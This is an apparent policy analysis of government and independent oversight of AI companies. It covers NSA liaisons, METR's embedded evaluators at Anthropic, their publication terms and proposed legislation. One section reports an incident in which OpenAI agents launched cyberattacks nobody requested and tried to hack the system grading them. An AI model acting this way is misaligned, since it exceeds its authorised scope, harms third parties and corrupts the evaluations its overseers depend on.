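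There are still good reasons to use the NSA. It knows a great deal about how the best state hackers work, and this knowledge is needed both to protect AI companies and to evaluate their models. The obvious civilian alternative for testing models, the Commerce Department's centre, is weak. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued for putting the evaluations under a civilian agency, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. It also reports that the centre's staff answer to the White House, which has raised doubts about their independence. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) had earlier cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results.

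The government could reduce the conflict by separating liaisons from the NSA staff who test or buy models. Liaisons would report to a protection office that shares no files or managers with those staff, and would not move to either group for at least a year after their liaison work ends. In the long run, CISA would be a better agency for liaisons because it does not spy, but it would first need to replace many of the staff it has lost.

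### A hypothetical year inside an AI company

The following case is invented but uses existing American rules. In January 2027 the NSA places an officer in the security team of an AI company listed on a US stock exchange. The officer stays for a year and is paid by the NSA. The officer can read security alerts but not customer records or staff messages, and cannot copy model weights. The company's security chief has a Top Secret clearance, but its chief executive does not.

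In March the officer notices that an engineer has been downloading code at night. The officer asks the NSA about it, and a classified report links the engineer to a foreign intelligence service.

The FBI must be told about suspected foreign spying because it leads counterintelligence inside the United States. Defense Department rules require staff, including those of the NSA, to report such suspicions to a counterintelligence office. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, also requires them to tell the attorney general about certain crimes by people outside government. The officer can tell the company's security chief about the downloads immediately, since that information belongs to the company. The security chief can see the classified report only if the agency that controls it agrees.

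The FBI may then prefer to leave the engineer in place and watch, while the company will want to cut off access before more code is taken. The agreement should let the company restrict anyone's access based on its own evidence, without asking permission. It should also require the government to warn a named, cleared person within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, if a suspect can access model weights.

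The company will also need evidence it can use openly, because it cannot fairly dismiss an engineer over a report that neither the engineer nor the personnel department may read. The officer could ask for a tearline (a version of the report cleared for wider release) or suggest which of the company's own logs to examine. The officer should not search the engineer's messages, because the NSA would then be investigating someone in the United States through a colleague's login, without the legal controls that normally apply.

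In June, the officer reads an alert showing that hackers copied some training code three weeks earlier. Management has not told anyone outside the company.

The officer should first tell the security chief and the company's lawyers, because the duty to report usually falls on the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that it would matter to a reasonable investor. A company may not unreasonably delay that decision. If the company is a defence contractor and the breach affected certain Defense Department information, it normally has 72 hours to tell the department. If the hackers took only code and the company reasonably judges the loss immaterial, it may have no federal duty to report.

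The officer has no general duty to tell the SEC. But if the evidence points to a foreign state, the same counterintelligence rules apply as in March, whatever the company prefers. The company should know this before it signs. The agreement should list the kinds of breach the officer will always report, and could give the company a short period, such as a day, to report those itself. For all other breaches, the NSA could use technical traces of the attack to warn other companies without naming the victim.

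The officer now also knows something that could move the share price. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars federal employees from trading on non-public information they learn through their jobs. The agreement could more simply ban the officer from holding shares in any AI company during the placement.

In September the officer hears in a meeting that the company will release a new model in six weeks, and that the model is much better than the last one at finding software flaws.

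The officer should not normally tell anyone at the NSA the date or the test results. The June executive order lets the company choose whether to give the government early access. Sharing them would take away part of that choice, because the NSA could start to press for access before the company had decided whether to offer it. Section 1905, the criminal law on confidential business information, should keep the officer from telling a rival. It is much less clear that the law would stop the officer from telling NSA colleagues who have an official use for the information.

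The agreement should therefore ban the officer from reporting release plans or model capabilities to the people who test or buy models, and ban those people from asking about them. The ban on asking matters because the NSA writes the officer's appraisal, and few people find it easy to refuse their own managers. The company would deal with the testing scheme through someone else.

There should be an exception for serious danger. If the officer learns that the model can break into a system that hospitals depend on, and that the company plans to release the model anyway, silence would be indefensible. The officer could tell one named senior official and the company at the same time. Companies may worry that an agency would apply this exception too broadly, so an inspector general should review each use.

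Engineers will avoid an officer who reports everything, so the NSA would learn very little from a placement without these terms, though the terms might make the officer seem less useful to the agency.

### Vetting foreign-born staff

Government vetting could drive away the researchers that AI companies most need, many of whom were born abroad. Mitch and colleagues warn that requiring clearances for sensitive jobs could shut these people out and slow progress. The databases used for vetting also contain mistakes and old information. A pass–fail check would be especially harsh, since a researcher could lose a job because their name was confused with someone else's and never learn why.

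The threat from insiders is real, though, and a private employer cannot check for foreign intelligence ties by itself. A government programme that checked chemical plant staff against a terrorist watchlist found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Spies are harder to detect with such checks, because a competent intelligence service will try to recruit someone with a clean record.

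The fairest approach is to vet people based on what they can access rather than where they were born. Everyone who can copy model weights, including US citizens, would go through the same check. This would also fit US employment law, which generally bans employers from discriminating by national origin. The government should report specific concerns to the company and let it decide. The person being vetted should be able to correct errors, even if officials can share only a summary of the evidence.

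An embedded liaison should stay out of these decisions. Foreign-born engineers may already be nervous about working near an intelligence officer, and they are less likely to report a suspicious approach from their home country if they think the officer can end their careers.

### Companies in dispute with the government

The word "willing" in section 4(c) may mean less for a company in a dispute with the government. Section 3(b) of the same memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the armed forces from using an AI system they depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that observers largely regard the clause as a response to the Pentagon's dispute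 with Anthropic, which had refused to relax its limits on some military uses.

A company in a dispute with the government might accept a liaison it does not want in order to look cooperative, or refuse one for fear that the officer would gather evidence for the government's side. The government could also punish the company by withdrawing its warnings, which would mainly help foreign spies.

The memorandum partly addresses this by letting agencies grant waivers of up to a year, and it lists threat intelligence sharing among the possible reasons. Section 3(b) applies to contracts, so an unpaid liaison agreement might fall outside it. A dispute also need not end all cooperation, since the NSA continued to use Mythos while its parent department was in court with Anthropic.

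But waivers depend on the goodwill of agency heads, who must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A firmer protection would be a clause in the liaison agreement requiring threat warnings to continue during any contract dispute and allowing either side to end the placement with a month's notice and no penalty. The officer should also have no part in the dispute and no access to the company's legal papers.

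### Unequal help for rivals

If the government places liaisons only in the largest companies, smaller rivals will be easier to steal from and may also miss early hints about policy. Small AI developers already have a similar complaint about the testing scheme. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

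It is reasonable to protect the most dangerous models first, and those mostly belong to large companies. A thief gains more from a frontier model than from one that is two years behind. But the government should publish its criteria for choosing companies, so that a small company with a very capable model can claim a place and nobody can win one through political friendships.

Most of the information should also reach companies that have no liaison. The September advisory on distillation was public, and a liaison's tearlines could go to every developer facing the same threat. Mitch and colleagues suggest an information-sharing centre for AI companies, if the companies want one. Small companies could also share a liaison, provided the officer keeps each company's business secrets from the others.

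### Too few officials

The government is short of the security specialists it would need to send to AI companies. Mitch and colleagues found that government red teams struggled to recruit and keep staff, and that cuts in early 2025 had shrunk CISA's red teams. They also found a large backlog at the agency that investigates applicants for security clearances. AI companies make the shortage worse by hiring the same specialists at higher pay.

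IFP's quarterly exercises would be especially hard to staff. Testing five companies every quarter would take 20 exercises a year. If each took eight months, as CISA's test of the federal agency did, the government would need more than 13 teams working all year (20 × 8 ÷ 12). The exercises would therefore have to be much shorter, and government red teams would lose some of the patience that makes them better than commercial ones.

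A liaison program needs far fewer people: one officer for each of the same five companies, plus a few staff at headquarters to approve tearlines and answer questions. Finding good enough officers is harder, because a junior officer who knows little about AI would mostly forward emails, and agencies badly need their best people for other work. Agencies could begin with two or three experienced officers and compare how quickly those companies and others act on warnings. If there is no difference after a year, the officers should go back to their agencies.

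## Independent evaluators given desks inside AI companies

Anthropic has given desks, laptops and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The six have no official powers, and their job is to check Anthropic's safety practices, not to protect the company from spies. Much more is public about the terms of their placement than about any partnership under NSPM-11.

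### Amodei's September commitment

The plan first appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argued that companies should slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei named the incident after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

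The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

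The plan needs evaluators who can check that companies are slowing down, because a company that does so loses ground if its competitors only pretend to. Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what people intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model.

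GovAI's research paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later in September, makes a broader case for embedding evaluators. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces shortly before release, but much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. A company might use a new model to write code and run experiments for months before releasing it, and a test just before release would come too late to catch a problem in that period. GovAI also argues that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls, since an evaluator can read a sensitive document on the company's own laptop instead of being sent a copy.

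### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR is so far the only organisation with employee-like access. It had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the placement on 15 October and named two other evaluators, the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

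SecureBio's earlier work shows how much an evaluator can learn without working inside the company. For a trial review of one section of a risk report, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives these details and a full account of METR's terms. An evaluator inside the company could have asked a colleague most of those questions and had answers the same day. More importantly, someone inside may come across a problem that an outsider would never have thought to ask about.

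Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this sort of work. In the long run, Anthropic would like the money to come from government or a fund with several contributors, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic has also been talking with METR and other non-profits about trials in which the evaluators use their own money, 春夏冬 reports.

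METR is funded mainly by donations. It refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction, and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It does accept significant free access to the companies' models, which it needs for evaluations, research and engineering.

Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear whether METR's free use of Anthropic's models meets that test. If Anthropic withdrew it, METR would have to pay or do less research, though it could still get models from other developers. Accenture is a harder case, because Anthropic pays for its evaluations and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's fees, but a damning report on a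 leading model could put off its own customers. It is therefore better suited to testing safeguards than to judging whether Anthropic should slow down.

### What METR's team may see

The six have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR's team can see everything not on a short list of exclusions, whereas in an ordinary outside review the company chooses what to hand over.

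Anthropic excludes, for example, customer data, communications protected by lawyer–client privilege, and the architecture, or internal design, of its models. It says it excludes architecture because evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies and might leak something by accident. Architectural details would be valuable to a rival and usually have little bearing on risk. If they matter to an assessment, Anthropic can approve their release to the team.

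These exclusions seem reasonable. METR can judge most safety practices without reading what customers type, and the FBI's shared office showed the risk of giving people who work side by side easy access to customer records. The exclusion for architecture is less clearly reasonable, because the company decides whether a detail is relevant and the evaluators may not know enough about it to argue.

Anthropic also limits where the information can go. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR must keep its other staff away from their work, including those who deal with Anthropic on other projects. Without this separation, Anthropic's secrets could accidentally reach a rival or a regulator. METR has carried out pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute, and has a contract to advise the European AI Office.

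The terms for ending the access are much less clear. Anthropic does not appear to have published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice it must give, whether it needs a reason, or whether METR could still publish what it had learned after leaving. The right to publish matters most, because with it in place Anthropic would gain little by removing the team just before an awkward report. A clause giving the evaluators 60 days after any dismissal to finish and release their work would remove much of the suspicion.

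### What METR may publish

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, which 春夏冬 sets out.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow investigation needs, as Anthropic decides | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Wider than tier 1 | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in defined categories |
| 3 (METR) | Like an employee's, including the training process and safeguards | As in tier 2 |

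METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices even if the company dislikes it. Anthropic can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

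The weak point is that Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into one of the categories. If the two sides disagree, readers will learn that METR objected but not who was right. Anthropic could appoint a third person, bound by the same secrecy, to settle these disputes. Another option is a time limit on the secrecy, since a technical secret that would help a rival this month may be of little use in a year.

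A right to publish also doesn't oblige evaluators to report what they find. If they discovered on a Monday that managers planned to ignore a serious safety problem that Friday, they wouldn't have the weeks needed for a careful public report, and nothing in the announced terms lets METR delay the decision. GovAI recommends clear escalation procedures, continuous access, and detailed reports at least every quarter. In practice, the evaluators would escalate a problem first to a named executive, then to the board, and then, if the danger is great enough, to a named government office. Anthropic and METR should agree on the executive and the office in advance.

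### The first published assessments

METR published three relevant assessments within a month of the announcement. It did the first under older, much less generous terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

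The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards. They also recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information that it had removed from the public version of its report. Anthropic probably did not welcome these findings or the recommendation, but it did not block the review, which counts in its favour. However, a veto matters most when a review's conclusion is alarming, and this review found the risk to be low.

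The other two assessments appeared on 5 November and drew on far more private information. In one, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But they thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Findings like this justify embedding because they concern a company's judgement about its own rules.

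METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more troubling for the arrangement. It examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

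For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR may have agreed to the work on separate terms, in which case the announced terms have yet to be tested in practice. Otherwise, the categories are much wider than they sounded. Anthropic should say which terms apply to each assessment.

Some of these redactions are reasonable. If the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it would help every rival do so, and Amodei's plan is to slow AI development. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed overall. Other experts might well have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

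Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" company claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The essay therefore recommends that investigators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, who could otherwise visit a company and give a reassuring verdict that nobody can check.

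Cotra admits that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's August report on the OpenAI incident, for example, described its methods but left out its prompts and code. The November redactions went much further because they removed evidence as well as working materials.

### OpenAI's promise and the White House Accord

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that OpenAI would do the same, according to a headline that 春夏冬 quotes. GovAI wrote in September that the chief executives of frontier AI companies had committed to hosting embedded assessments. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident does not fulfill Altman's promise, because it came earlier and dealt with one event.

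OpenAI's promise to "do the same" is vague. Anthropic's commitment was also vague in September, and outsiders could judge it only in October, when the company named METR and described what its team could see and publish. OpenAI's commitment needs the same details. Having the same evaluators at both companies, or at least evaluators who use the same methods, would be especially useful because each company will want to know whether the other is really slowing down. If METR worked at both, it would have to keep its two teams apart while comparing their findings. This would be difficult but not impossible if both companies agreed in advance on a few figures to share.

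The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a voluntary pledge by AI companies. Anthropic, which signed it, describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This pledge is much weaker than what Amodei had proposed. A company would seem to have kept it by hiring an auditor who visits once a year to compare the company's written procedures with its records. Anthropic's description includes no requirement for ongoing access, a desk, or a right to publish without approval.

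Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". This is fair if "similar" covers any outside scrutiny, but it overstates what the Accord advocated if the word means embedded evaluators. The difference could matter in a year's time, when one company may cite its six resident evaluators and another an auditor's letter, and both will say they have honoured the Accord.

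### Can a guest check the host?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The essay appeared on 16 September, a month before Anthropic published its terms, so some of the criticism needs updating, though most does not.

The complaint about closeness is based partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

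METR can reply that few people understand how frontier models work, that most of them know one another, and that it discloses any conflict it cannot remove. Its assessments so far do not look biased by friendship. But friendship usually affects which questions people press rather than what they conclude, and this is hard to see in a published report. METR could keep anyone with close personal ties to Anthropic's staff off the team of six, and say that it has done so. It would lose a few good candidates at most.

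The objection about size is stronger. METR's website lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. If all six people at Anthropic are technical, they are about a quarter of that group, and the separation rules make it hard for them to help with other projects. Four placements of this size would occupy nearly all of METR's technical staff. Even the New York Fed's smallest teams for large financial firms have had twice as many people as the team at Anthropic. Anthropic's answer is to bring in more evaluators over time and help pay for new capacity, but it takes years to learn to judge a frontier company's training process, and the companies themselves want to hire people who can do it.

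Six people may be enough to examine a few important questions in depth each quarter, but they cannot watch a whole company. So they should choose their own questions and keep some secret until they begin, because managers who know what the next report will cover can tidy up that area first.

Gyges' point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic chose METR, decides what counts as confidential, and can presumably decline to renew the arrangement. A bank cannot do any of this with a resident examiner. METR also cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release, so even a highly critical report would affect the company only through the reactions of others, such as customers, investors, employees and lawmakers.

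The likely reactions of the public and job applicants give AI companies some reason to keep evaluators who criticize them. Anthropic has publicly presented hosting evaluators as a good practice, so sending METR home after a critical report would look terrible. Amodei also argues that good practices spread because job applicants prefer companies that follow them. But this pressure is weakest when it is needed most. A company that believes it is about to lose the race, or that has something serious to hide, may decide to accept a week of bad press.

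Gyges also says the proposal is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems too harsh, since a company that wanted to escape scrutiny had easier ways than letting outsiders talk to its staff and publish without its permission. The fear behind the remark is more reasonable. Lawmakers might see desks and laptops at Anthropic and conclude that no law is necessary. Amodei's November proposal is the best answer to that fear.

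### Putting embedded evaluators into law

In November Amodei outlined possible US legislation on frontier AI. It had five elements:

1. Requirements to assess risks.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people.
5. Measures to pace the development of AI more generally.

Amodei called this an early outline, and said that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following it voluntarily and hoped to formalise them.

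Amodei never disputed the complaint that Anthropic's commitment doesn't bind its rivals, and a law would address it. The September essay had already called for governments to require the same of other companies. Without a law, a company that refuses to host evaluators saves money and better protects its secrets, and the public learns most about companies with little to hide.

But if a law only required each company to host an evaluator, companies would look for the friendliest one, so the other problems would remain. Lawmakers would also have to decide who appoints, pays and can remove the evaluators. In one workable scheme, an agency would keep a list of approved organisations and assign one to each company for a fixed term. The companies would pay into a common fund, and could object to an evaluator only for a specific reason, such as a conflict of interest. Evaluators would have a legal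 right of entry and a duty to report certain incidents, and a company that misled them would face a fine.

The law should not set a detailed pass mark yet. If Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, any official threshold would probably be wrong within a year, and companies would train their staff and models to meet it. Access and publication are easier to write into law than safety. Anthropic noted in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The voluntary placements should be used to develop these standards.

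Amodei has an obvious interest in a legal requirement to host evaluators. Anthropic already hosts them, so the requirement would cost it little and its competitors more. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Applying the requirement only to developers of the most capable models, for whom a handful of evaluators is a trivial expense, and denying Anthropic's preferred evaluators a permanent place on the list would reduce that danger.

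### Would government staff do it better?

Government inspectors would solve the problem of consent, because Congress could give them the same right to enter an AI company that resident inspectors have at nuclear plants, along with the power to impose penalties. With security clearances, they could compare what they saw at the company with classified threat reports. Voters can also, at least in principle, hold a government to account for bad inspections, which they cannot do with a non-profit funded by donations.

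Such inspectors would most naturally work for CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.

Informal instructions should worry people most. Elected leaders are entitled to direct a government agency, but a phone call from a presidential adviser, like the FBI's spoken requests for call records, leaves no record for an investigator to find. If an inspector found a serious problem at a company the president liked, or a trivial one at a company in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic has been, the public could not tell whether the inspector's report reflected the evidence or the call.

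None of this shows that anybody at the White House has changed a finding. Some contact is inevitable, since officials who coordinate AI policy need to know what the government's own experts think. But bank supervision relies on everyone believing that an examiner's conclusion is the examiner's own, and CAISSI would now have trouble persuading companies or the public that its conclusions are its own. Companies might also share less with inspectors if they suspected that their secrets would reach political staff or the agencies that buy their models.

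METR has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a government agency. It can publish findings that embarrass a company or a government, and it already has people who can read a training log, but it cannot compel Anthropic to give it access. It therefore makes sense for the government to supply the legal power and for independent organisations to supply most of the people, much as public authorities regulate the private firms that audit company accounts. The evaluators would investigate and publish their findings, while the agency would enforce the right of entry, punish companies that lied, and handle anything classified.

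Officials would still have some influence, because they would decide who is on the approved list. An administration that wanted to avoid trouble could fill it with timid organisations. Congress could make this harder by writing the qualifications into the law, requiring the agency to publish its reasons for adding or removing anyone, and letting rejected evaluators appeal to a court. It should also require evaluators to publish their main findings at the same time as they send them to the government, so that officials cannot ask for changes first.

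Building such a system would take years, even if Congress acted quickly. In the meantime, CAISSI could send one or two technical staff, at little cost, to watch how METR's team works, with Anthropic's agreement and no access to its commercial plans. They would learn what a future inspector needs to see. The centre would first have to protect those staff from informal instructions, or METR's sources inside the company would soon stop talking.
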